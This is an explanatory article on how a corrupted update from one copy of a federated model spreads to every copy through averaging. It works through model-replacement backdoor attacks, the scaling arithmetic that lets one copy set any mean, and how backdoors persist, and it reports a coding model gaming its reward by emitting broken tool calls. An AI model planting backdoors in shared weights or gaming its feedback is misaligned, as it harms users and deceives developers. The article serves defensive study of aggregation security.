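# How one corrupted copy's update can reach every copy of an AI model through aggregation

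## How copies of a model learn separately and are merged

A company that offers an AI model usually runs many copies of it at once, each doing different work. If the copies can learn from that work, they become different from one another, and the company may want to combine what they have learned into one model and replace every copy with it. Engineers have merged copies this way since the 2010s, mostly with small models on phones, and call it federated learning. The training data can stay where it is, and every copy benefits from what any one of them learns. But the merge can also spread a harmful change from one copy to all the others.

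### Weights and local updates

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network gives useful outputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. Two networks with the same design and the same weights are the same model, so a company can start as many identical copies as its computers can hold.

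A copy (federated-learning papers call it a client, a worker or a participant) starts its local training from the shared weights. It takes a small batch of its own data and measures how wrong its outputs are. Then it computes whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with more batches, often going through its data several times. The local update is the difference between the weights it ends with and the shared weights it started from. It has one number per weight, which is positive if training raised the weight and negative if training lowered it.

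### One round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the merge its standard form and called it federated averaging, or FedAvg. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. One round goes like this:

1. A central server picks some of the copies at random and sends them the current shared weights. It leaves the rest out for efficiency, since adding more copies helps less and less beyond a certain point.
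2. Each chosen copy trains on its own data.
3. Each returns its new weights or, what comes to the same thing, its local update. The data never leave the device.
4. The server aggregates: it takes a weighted mean of the local updates and adds that mean to the shared weights.
5. The server sends the new shared weights out, and the next round begins from them.

Steps 4 and 5 together make up synchronization. In symbols, the whole round is

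G(t+1) = G(t) + Σᵢ wᵢ (Lᵢ − G(t)), with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

G(t) is the list of shared weights at the start of round t, and G(t+1) is the list after the merge. Lᵢ is copy i's list after its local training, so Lᵢ − G(t) is its local update. wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is copy i's share in the mean. The sum Σᵢ runs over all the copies that took part in the round. Because the shares add up to one, G(t) cancels out, and the new shared model is the weighted mean of the local models, Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ.

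For example, three copies with equal shares might all start a round with a particular weight at 0.50. Local training moves it to 0.53 in the first copy, 0.51 in the second and 0.58 in the third. The updates are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.08, and their mean is 0.04, so all three copies hold 0.54 after the round.

McMahan and colleagues make each copy's share proportional to its data, so a phone with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, use equal shares instead, because an attacker could otherwise inflate its own share. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, add a global learning rate, a factor by which the server multiplies the whole sum. At one setting, the mean of the local models replaces the shared model, as in the formula above, and at lower settings the shared model moves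 only part of the way toward that mean.

McMahan and colleagues started from a case where averaging the copies' weights gives a good model. If every copy takes exactly one training step on all its data, and the server averages the resulting weights in proportion to how much data each copy has, the result equals one step on all the data pooled together. They then let the copies take many steps between merges, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with merging after every step. With many steps, the average no longer exactly matches training on the pooled data, and for neural networks it can in principle be an arbitrarily bad model.

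They tested this with pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. Averaging two networks that had started from different random weights gave a poor network, but when both had started from the same weights, the average made considerably smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this common starting point and restores it every round. Copies of one model have it from the beginning.

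### Where a corrupted update comes from

McMahan and colleagues noted that some devices would "never respond or send corrupted updates", but they did not address the problem in their paper. A corrupted update is any local update that would make the shared model worse in a way its owners do not want. It can have at least three quite different causes.

A deliberate attacker can corrupt a copy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suppose that malware has taken over one or a few phones. The attacker then controls each phone's data and training procedure, can edit the resulting weights by hand before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round, but does not control the server's aggregation or the other phones. This gives the attacker more power than in ordinary data poisoning, where the attacker can only add bad examples to the training set. The usual aim is a backdoor, meaning unwanted behaviour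 that appears only on certain inputs while the model otherwise works as before. In one of their test cases, which Wen and colleagues reuse, a keyboard model learns to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The same method could put advertising into people's typing suggestions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that in a system with millions of phones, nobody can ensure that none of them is malicious.

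Even without an attacker, a technical fault such as a bug in the training software, a failing memory chip or a broken transmission can turn an update into noise or keep it from arriving.

The last cause, an honest copy whose goals shifted through its work, is the hardest to identify. Such a copy follows the prescribed training correctly, on real tasks, but ends up pursuing something its developers did not intend. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani and Arike, discusses agents that keep learning after release. Its post on safety, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, compares this with human jobs, where people rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about their time and people in sales often become better at manipulating others. A developer can choose the training tasks carefully before release, but afterwards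 customers supply the tasks, and doing well at them becomes the training objective.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users sometimes push back when the assistant refuses a request, and most of those who do have a legitimate reason. The assistant learns this pattern, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody attacked it.

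Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, found some real evidence of the same kind when training its coding model, Composer, on live user feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training system at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to avoid bad marks by emitting broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and corrected the reward. These bad habits don't show that the model's goals had changed, but ordinary work with flawed feedback was enough to produce them.

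A poisoned update is one that comes from an attacker. A misaligned update is one that moves the model's goals or conduct away from what its developers intended, whether or not an attacker is involved. Goal drift, a gradual change in a copy's goals, can produce a misaligned update. A copy that has drifted without an attacker's involvement computes its update by the same procedure as the other copies, so the update need not be unusually large or odd in form.

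### Byzantine copies

Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may do anything at all. The term comes from a 1982 puzzle by Leslie Lamport and two colleagues, in which generals of the Byzantine army must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied the idea to model training in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), where they asked whether training can still succeed when up to f of n workers are Byzantine. A Byzantine copy may send random numbers, or an update that an attacker has designed to look normal. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Chen, Su and Xu also treat a machine as Byzantine if the server receives no message from it.

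The model is appealing because motives do not matter in it. A robust aggregation rule stays close to the honest updates even when up to f of the n updates are arbitrary, so it works against attackers, faults and drifted copies alike. But the designer has to assume a value for f in advance, say 10 out of 100, and the server does not know which 10 updates are bad. A plausible f is harder to choose for honest drift than for attackers or independent faults, because copies that do the same kind of work under the same flawed incentives may well drift together, and their number can then exceed f without anyone planning it.

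Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that research on Byzantine-tolerant training at the time aimed to guarantee convergence, meaning that training still settles on a solution. A model can converge and do its main task well even if it contains a backdoor.

### Where merging happens in late 2026

Phones are the oldest case. What people type on them is private and differs from the text on public websites. It also needs no separate labelling, because the next word a person types is the correct prediction. McMahan and colleagues expected each phone to take part in a few rounds a day, and only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. In 2022, Wen and colleagues cited several descriptions, published between 2019 and 2022, of industrial systems that use federated averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated models as continuously updated throughout their deployment, so a malicious phone always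 has another chance to be chosen.

Copies of a large language model usually exchange much less than their full set of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *AlignFed* (Wang, Gao and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this type for devices that run at very different speeds. Each device trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen model, which cuts the number of weights it has to train by more than 95 per cent. It then uploads only the change in those matrices, with a tag for the version of the shared model it started from. The server does not wait for slow devices, so it has to reconcile updates that start from different versions. Wang, Gao and Wang tested this research system on benchmark datasets with two language models. It is an example of current federated fine-tuning, but it is not evidence of wide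 commercial use.

Averaging was used inside data centres before FedAvg. McMahan and colleagues cite earlier work on speech recognition and other tasks that used at most 16 machines on a fast network. Connections between distant data centres are slow, so, as with phones, there is reason to train for long stretches and merge rarely. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, has each site train a language model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their weight changes. Where one company owns all the sites, faults are probably a bigger worry than hostile participants.

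Copies of most chat models do not learn from use after release, so they have no separate updates to merge. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the normal sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Under this sequence, developers may collect feedback and train a new version, but the version in use does not learn from its users. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 ICML paper, likewise calls language models "mostly static artifacts" in deployment. A chatbot can remember a user's name without any change to its weights because its software stores the name in a separate database and looks it up, as Transformer explains.

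Composer is a partial exception. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into a training signal. It then adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and can ship a new version about every five hours. But this training is a single central process that uses pooled data. No copy of Composer learns by itself, so there are no local updates to merge.

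### Why researchers expect copies to share what they learn

The usual argument for pooling what a model's copies learn starts from the limits of frozen models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in June 2025 that a model that cannot improve on the job will not replace most office workers, however clever it is at the start. Once models can learn on the job, they can also "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), which people cannot do, so one AI in effect learns every job at once. The model with the most users would then improve fastest, which gives its provider a strong commercial reason to pool what the copies learn.

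Subramani, Arike and their co-authors expect something similar because they think it would be inefficient for agents that learn at work to pass on their lessons only by writing to one another during a task. They expect such agents to share a memory bank or even the same weight updates, and they see an early form of this in coding agents, which already read a common file of instructions while working on a project. People can read a text file and delete a bad line, but weight updates are much harder to inspect.

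Cost may also favor a shared model. In August 2026 Patel pointed out, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that hardware serves a set of weights efficiently only when thousands of requests use it at once. Serving one person a private, continually updated version could be a hundred times less compute-efficient. Large firms could afford their own versions, but everyone else would more likely use a shared model, and what that model learned from them would have to go into the common weights.

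Frequent merging of weights is not certain. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and Patel acknowledges that merging many users' versions into one model may be harder than updating each separately. Developers could also retrain centrally on pooled records instead of merging, as Cursor does. In *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast scenario, developers add a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. A co-author pointed this out in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. At the time, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and the co-author gave the same odds for the end of 2028. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. He expected it to disrupt safety checks that assume a finished model, and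 he asked how a company that pools learning across users would stop some of them from planting backdoors in the shared model.

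## How one update reaches every copy through averaging

Synchronization spreads a corrupted update of any size to every copy, including those that contributed no update that round. The update's strength depends on how the average weights each copy. If n copies have equal weight, each update enters the shared model at 1/n of its original size.

### Seven copies and one weight

Take a single weight and seven copies with equal shares. Six honest copies return updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, measured in some small unit. These add up to 6, so their mean is 1.0. The change that all seven copies receive depends on the seventh update:

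| Seventh update | Sum of all seven | Mean, applied to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| −13 | −7 | −1.0 |
| −20 | −14 | −2.0 |

At −1, the seventh update is about as large as the honest ones but points the other way. The shared weight still moves in the honest direction, but only by 0.71, so every copy ends the round 0.29 lower than it would have if the seventh update had also been 1.0. Among 100 copies, the same update would have lowered the result by only 0.02. The seventh copy's own training moved its weight by −1, but after synchronization its weight has moved by +0.71, like the rest. Averaging can therefore also pull back a copy that drifted unintentionally.

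Averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so a corrupted copy can make its update large enough to offset the division by seven. An update of −6 would exactly cancel the six honest ones and leave the weight unchanged, and anything below −6 would reverse the direction for every copy. At −13 the mean is exactly −1, so every copy moves to where only the seventh had gone in the milder case.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) describes the same balance in terms of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a fraction α of the copies is malicious, and the malicious and honest copies push the weights in exactly opposite directions. If their gradients (the slopes that training follows) are equally steep, the malicious copies outweigh the honest ones once their learning rate is more than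 (1 − α)/α times the honest rate. That factor is 6 when one copy in seven is malicious, as in the example, and 9 when one in ten is.

### One copy can set any weighted mean

The problem is not limited to equal shares. Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that it affects every linear rule, meaning any rule in which the server multiplies each update by a fixed number other than zero and adds up the results. Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the updates, each a list with one number per weight, and λ₁, …, λₙ the multipliers. The rule is then

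F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ.

**Lemma.** For any list of numbers U, a single Byzantine copy can make F equal to U.

**Proof.** Let copy n be the Byzantine one, and let it send

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The server multiplies this by λₙ, which gives U minus all the honest terms. It then adds the honest terms, and U remains. ∎

In the seven-copy example, every multiplier is 1/7 and the honest terms add up to 6/7. To make the average −1, the seventh copy has to send (−1 − 6/7) × 7 = −13, the number in the table.

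Federated averaging is a linear rule whether the shares are equal or proportional to each copy's data, so changing the shares only changes how large the bad update must be to have the same effect. Setting the bad copy's share to zero would block its update, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to identify the bad copy.

The lemma assumes that the Byzantine copy knows all the other updates and that the server accepts updates of any size. Either assumption may fail in practice. The first matters less, because averaging also shrinks the error from a wrong guess. If the honest updates had added up to 6.5 instead of 6, sending −13 would have produced −0.93, which is still close to the target. The second matters a great deal, because a simple cap on update size would rule out −13. The lemma also describes the worst case. A copy whose goals have shifted through ordinary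 work has no reason to scale up its update, so its influence in one round is closer to that of the −1 in the table.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a practical attack, which they called model replacement. The attacker starts from the current shared model G(t) and trains a backdoored version of it, X. The aim is to make X the next shared model. In their version of federated averaging, the share wᵢ of every chosen participant is η/n, where η is the global learning rate and n counts all participants, not only those chosen for the round. Setting G(t+1) equal to X in the formula for a round and solving for the attacker's own update gives

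(n/η)(X − G(t)) − Σ (Lᵢ − G(t)), with the sum over the honest participants' updates only.

This is the update from the lemma's proof with every multiplier equal to η/n. The first term is the change the attacker wants, multiplied by n/η to make up for the averaging. The second term cancels the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see.

Near convergence, when further training hardly improves the model, the attacker can leave out the second term. Early in training, the honest updates have a lot in common because all copies are still learning the same basic patterns. Later, the updates mostly reflect quirks of each participant's data, and they nearly cancel when added. For example, six honest updates might be −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their sum is zero, so an attacker who controls a seventh copy can make the mean −1 by sending −7, without knowing any of the honest updates.

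*Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) derives the attack from a stronger assumption than it needs, that each honest update is close to zero near convergence. The attack only needs the sum of the honest updates to be small, which is easier to satisfy than the paper's assumption when participants have very different data and their individual updates stay large. The paper adds that several attackers in the same round can divide the enlargement factor among themselves.

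The factor can also be approximate. In a word-prediction test where full replacement required a factor of 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also got high backdoor accuracy with smaller factors, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who does not know n or η can raise the factor each round and check whether the shared model has the backdoor. Attackers can also shape an update to get past a server's outlier checks.

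### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. One was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 participants, 10 of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds, and tried this with green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Only the attacker had training images with these features.

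The other task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts. Each of the 83,293 users counted as a participant, with 247 posts on average, and 100 users trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a particular word. Both networks were small by present standards. The image network had 2.7 million weights and the word network had 10 million. The enlargement factor was about 100 in both tasks.

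In the main test, the server selected one attacker in one round, with 5 rounds before the attack and 95 after it. The shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to nearly 100 per cent and then gradually declined, while its accuracy on the main task did not change. When the attacker trained on the same kind of poisoned data but did not enlarge the update, averaging removed almost all of the update's effect and the shared model did not learn the backdoor. In a further word-prediction test, a single update installed ten backdoors. Each worked at least 90 per cent of the time right afterwards, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one per cent.

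The figure for images comes from a narrow test, since the team measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs kept out of training. But the effect does not depend on this test. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many published attacks under common conditions, repeated the single-round attack with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger. Under plain averaging, the attack succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 per cent on handwritten characters. The attacker in this benchmark was stronger, however, because it controlled 10 per cent of the participants and used all of them in the same round.

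Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let the server select attackers at random over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling 1 per cent of the participants did as well using model replacement as one controlling 20 per cent using unscaled poisoning. For word prediction, attackers making up 0.01 per cent of the participants, or about eight users, achieved a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. This is high, since such a model generally predicts the next word correctly at most about 20 per cent of the time. The server chose 100 of 83,293 users per round, so it would select one of the eight attackers about once in 100 rounds on average. The result therefore depends mostly on how long a backdoor stays in the model after a single successful attack.

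### Why later training removes some backdoors

After the attacker leaves, further rounds of honest training usually weaken the backdoor. Researchers measure its lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack in which it still works more than a given share of the time, usually half.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain the decline with a model in which the backdoor depends on one weight. The attack sets this weight to a positive value, and in any later round honest training may push it down as a side effect of learning the ordinary task. If the ordinary task uses the weight, each round may undo the attack, so the backdoor is less likely to survive as rounds go by. The backdoor can stay if the ordinary task hardly uses the weight, because honest training then tends to change it little.

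In one *Neurotoxin* test, on a small word-prediction network trained on Reddit, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 11 rounds and to zero within 24. Dao and colleagues later pointed out that the *Neurotoxin* experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor. That tends to make a backdoor look more effective than it is, so its real lifespan may have been shorter.

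Bagdasaryan and colleagues found differences between backdoors that mostly fit this explanation. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars are more like the pictures that honest participants had. Among the word backdoors, those with a common opening such as "like driving", or a rare final word such as "Jeep", disappeared faster, although even "like driving Jeep" lasted more than 20 rounds. Honest users' posts probably contain common openings followed by other words. About 94 per cent of the word model's weights were embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a participant changed only the embeddings of words in its own posts. If few people write the trigger words, few updates change the weights that encode the backdoor.

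The accuracy of the image backdoors dropped after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker's slow training had found a small backdoored region close to the shared model. In their account, the first rounds of honest training moved the model out of that region, but the attack had already shifted it in the backdoor's direction, and later training often led it back. A test in the first few rounds after an attack could therefore miss a backdoor that returns later.

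Dao and colleagues compared several types of backdoor under plain averaging. In each round the server chose participants at random from a population that was 10 per cent malicious. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, and 300 honest rounds followed. Four of the types gave these results:

| Type of backdoor | CIFAR-10: highest success | CIFAR-10: lifespan in rounds | Handwriting: highest success | Handwriting: lifespan in rounds |
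|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 70.5% | 263 | 67.9% | 48 |
| Rare, unusual images | 50.5% | 0 | 94.0% | 198 |
| Optimized trigger (A3FL) | 98.2% | 299 | 61.6% | 40 |
| Optimized trigger (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 98.1% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 means the backdoor still worked when the experiment ended. Dao and colleagues argue that a fixed pattern fades because the model has merely memorized a link between the pattern and a label, and normal images with correct labels weaken that link. Backdoors that use rare images should last longer because honest data seldom contradict them. The handwriting results are consistent with this, but on CIFAR-10 the rare-image backdoor barely reached 50 per cent, so its lifespan of zero is weak evidence either way. The fixed pattern also lasted more than five times as long on one dataset as on the other, and a lifespan measured in one system does not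 reliably predict the lifespan in another.

An attacker optimizes a trigger by adjusting it until it resembles features that the model already associates with the target label. Optimized triggers were the most durable on CIFAR-10, but part of their success does not come from the poisoned updates. Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger fooled the model up to 60 per cent of the time before any poisoning. Later honest training cannot remove this part of the effect because the poisoned updates did not create it. *SPA* (2025) describes a similarly durable backdoor, whose success rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than 900 honest rounds of undefended averaging, while most of the others in the comparison faded quickly.

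*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that conflict with honest training is what matters. The researchers planted backdoors in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, then fine-tuned them on clean data, first on the task the backdoor targeted and then on unrelated ones. Each model was trained on its own, without averaging, so the study isolates the effect of later honest training. Ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

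They also used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, to measure how closely the changes required for the backdoor match those that clean training makes. On a sentiment task, clean training reduced the success rate of a conventional backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 from 100 to 70 per cent. Another backdoor, whose trigger the team had chosen to raise the similarity to 0.60, stayed at 100 per cent. When the two directions agree, each clean training step reinforces the backdoor. The comparison covers only two triggers, but it fits the one-weight explanation.

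Cui and colleagues also found that methods for preventing catastrophic forgetting, such as mixing old training data into the new or freezing part of the model, tend to preserve backdoors. Developers whose copies keep learning while deployed will probably need these methods, which would slow the forgetting that otherwise removes a bad update.

### Late attacks and training settings

Backdoors last longer when they enter the model late in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. In the earliest rounds it disappeared quickly, because the combined honest update was still large and overwrote the weights that held it. After about 1,000 rounds, as the model approached convergence, it tended to last a long time. Because honest updates cancel out near convergence, an attacker using model replacement can take over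 the shared model without knowing them, and later honest updates do less to remove the backdoor.

The honest copies' learning rate has a similar effect. Training schedules often lower it over time, which makes later honest updates smaller. Lachnit and Karame noticed that in the published test of A3FL, one of the optimized-trigger attacks, the honest copies' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When they kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79 per cent, though the model's ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7 per cent. Some of the backdoor's durability in the published test therefore came from the schedule rather than the attack.

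They then varied the honest copies' settings systematically, mostly with an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Of 100 participants, 10 were malicious, and 10 of the 100 trained in each round. The attack started at round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds, and training went on for another 4,000 so that they could watch the backdoor fade. For each of four attacks they compared the longest lifespan that the attacker could achieve:

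- Raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cut it by 87 to 100 per cent.
- Increasing the passes each honest copy makes over its own data from 2 to 20 cut it by more than 91 per cent.
- Reducing the batch size from 128 examples to 32, so that each pass contains more training steps, cut it by more than 70 per cent.
- Raising weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut it by 62 to 100 per cent.

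The first three make the honest copies' combined change larger. Weight decay, by contrast, acts even on weights that the ordinary task does not use, where a backdoor could otherwise survive for a long time. That may be why it had little effect on how well the attacks worked while they were under way but greatly affected how long the backdoors lasted.

With a good combination of settings and no defence, Lachnit and Karame shortened the lifespan of A3FL by 98.6 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. But in a regression over all their results, the settings accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in lifespan. The experiments used image classifiers, so the same values may not suit a language model.

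Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate lets poisoned updates take hold faster but also lets clean updates remove them faster once the attack stops. A low rate slows both processes, so a company that moves the shared model only a little at each merge will be harder to infect in any one round but slower to recover afterwards.

A model already in use has normally converged, so if its copies continue with the same kind of work, they are in the late phase of training, when backdoors are more likely to last. Copies learning new jobs may instead resemble a model early in training, because their honest updates can be large and share a direction. The closest evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks and found that ordinary backdoors weakened considerably but did not always vanish.

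### Repeated participation

A corrupted copy that takes part repeatedly can renew its effect before honest training removes it. As a rough model, suppose each corrupted update moves the shared weights a distance s toward the backdoor, and the honest updates in each round remove 5 per cent of the accumulated shift. If the copy appears once, less than half of s is left 14 rounds later. If it appears in every round, the shift grows toward s/0.05, or 20 times s, where honest training removes as much per round as the corrupted copy adds. If it appears every tenth round, the shift peaks at about 2.5 times s. Real networks are less regular, but this shows how an update too weak to matter once could matter if repeated.

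An attacker can also overcome a limit on update size by sending updates in many rounds. Zhang and colleagues capped the size of every update, so no single update could replace the model. The conventional attack then needed the attacker to take part in 40 rounds before all its word-prediction triggers worked every time. The attacker's updates made up only about 0.2 per cent of all the updates the server received.

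Wen and colleagues, who also capped updates, let their attacker contribute 100 times at random within the first 500 rounds, out of 20,000 contributions in total. When training ended, a conventional backdoor still worked 20 per cent of the time, and one that the attacker had trained against simulated future updates from other users worked 60 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore plan for later updates washing out the backdoor. A copy that went wrong by accident has no such plan, so its effect should decay more like that of the conventional backdoor.

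In tests of federated surveillance systems under FedAvg, *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that backdoor accuracy peaked at an average of 77.1 per cent when the attacker took part continuously and 56.7 per cent when it took part occasionally. Averaging in honest updates was not enough to fully remove the backdoor, even after occasional attacks.

The clearest recent case with language models is in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen participants fine-tuned a shared model, either Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B, over 24 rounds without a central server. Each participant sent its LoRA weights to three neighbours and averaged its own with the three sets it received. One malicious participant inserted a trigger word into 15 or 30 per cent of its training examples, depending on the dataset, and replaced the answers with refusals. It took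 part in every round but ignored what the others sent, so averaging never changed its own copy.

The honest participants never trained on a poisoned example, yet their models learned to refuse requests that contained the trigger. By the last three rounds, the models of the attacker's direct neighbours refused these requests 48 to 63 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model and dataset. The worst-affected honest participant reached 78 per cent in one setting, where the rate without an attacker was 5 per cent. The results varied a good deal between runs. With Llama on one dataset, the neighbours' average was only 31 per cent in one of the three runs.

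For about the first ten rounds, the neighbours' refusal rates looked the same as they would without an attack, and then they rose steeply. This may be because the weights shift gradually, while the model's behaviour changes only once the shift is large enough. A company that tested its shared model after each of the first ten merges would have found nothing wrong.

In this network, which has no server, each of the attacker's neighbours gives the attacker's weights a share of one quarter when averaging. A server averaging all 16 participants equally would give them only one sixteenth, but it would deliver that weaker change to all 16 at once. Without a server, the backdoor has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, as honest participants pass on part of the change when they send out their own weights in the next round.

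## Clipping, median and trimmed mean

A corrupted copy can reverse a plain average because the server accepts updates of any size. Clipping limits the size of each update. The median and the trimmed mean go further by removing any gain from sending a more extreme value. None of the three requires the server to know which copies are corrupted.

### How clipping works

The norm of an update is its length, which the server computes by squaring every number in the update, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The server chooses a limit S and multiplies each update by

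min(1, S / ‖update‖),

where ‖update‖ is the norm. If an update is no longer than S, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. A longer update shrinks to length S. With a limit of 10, for example, the server multiplies every number in an update of length 50 by 0.2. The update still points in the same direction, so clipping restricts how far a copy can pull the shared model but not where it pulls.

If n copies have equal shares, a clipped update adds at most S/n to the average in one round, and f bad copies that all push in the same direction add at most fS/n. In the seven-copy example, a limit of 1.2 leaves the six honest updates unchanged and turns −20 into −1.2. The average is then 0.69 instead of −2.0, so the bad copy still shrinks the average update but cannot reverse its direction.

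Lowering the limit S restricts attackers more, but it also shortens honest updates, especially those of copies with unusual data. A given limit will stop some backdoors and let others through, because some need larger changes than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the enlarged updates needed for several versions of their "pasta from Astoria" sentence and found norms from about 27 to 90. Versions with rare trigger words or common final words needed smaller updates.

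Some servers average the clipped updates and then add noise, a small random number centred on zero, to each weight. This combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one participant. The noise can disrupt a backdoor that depends on small, precise changes. It should harm the model's ordinary abilities less, since many copies reinforce them in every round.

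Noise is less useful against a steady push in one direction. The noise from different rounds partly cancels, so over 100 rounds it typically moves a weight only 10 times as far as it does in one round. A constant bias moves the weight 100 times as far as it does in one round, unless honest training corrects it.

### The dispute over clipping

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise on their word-prediction model, with 1,000 participants in a round. The attackers knew the clipping limit, because the server sends it to every participant, and kept their updates within it. When they controlled at least 50 participants, the attack still worked, and for some sentences it worked very well. At a limit of 15, it failed for five of the ten trigger sentences because they needed longer updates than the limit allowed. Tighter limits and stronger noise stopped the attack, but they also greatly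 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

Clipping did better in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019). They trained a small network on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. They tested two shares of malicious users, 3.3 per cent and 0.33 per cent, which correspond to one attacker in every round and one in every tenth round. The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious users and faded once that share fell below 1 per cent.

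In most rounds, 90 per cent of the honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting norms to 3 stopped the backdoor even with an attacker in every round, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Because the server divided each update by 30, the attacker could move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little noise, much less than a formal privacy guarantee would require, weakened the attack further.

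The test by Sun and colleagues was more favourable to clipping than the one by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Sun and colleagues gave honest participants correctly labelled examples of the 7s in question, so honest training could directly undo the backdoor. In the test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, probably few Reddit users wrote anything that contradicted the trigger sentences. That test also had 50 attackers push together in a single round and measured the backdoor immediately afterwards, before honest training could weaken it. Sun and colleagues claimed only that clipping worked against the attacks known at the time, and suggested that an attacker who expected to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy.

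Wen and colleagues confirmed this suspicion in 2022 with an attacker who planned for later honest updates. The attacker made only 0.5 per cent of all contributions, yet the backdoor survived clipping. Clipping therefore prevents an attacker from replacing the model in one step, but it does not reliably stop a patient attacker.

A separate argument for clipping is that real attackers would be rare. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier research on attacks that lower a model's general accuracy usually assumed 20 to 50 per cent of participants were malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. The paper estimates a realistic maximum of about 0.1 per cent for attackers who can only feed bad data into a phone's normal training, and 0.01 per cent for attackers who break into phones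 and edit the updates themselves.

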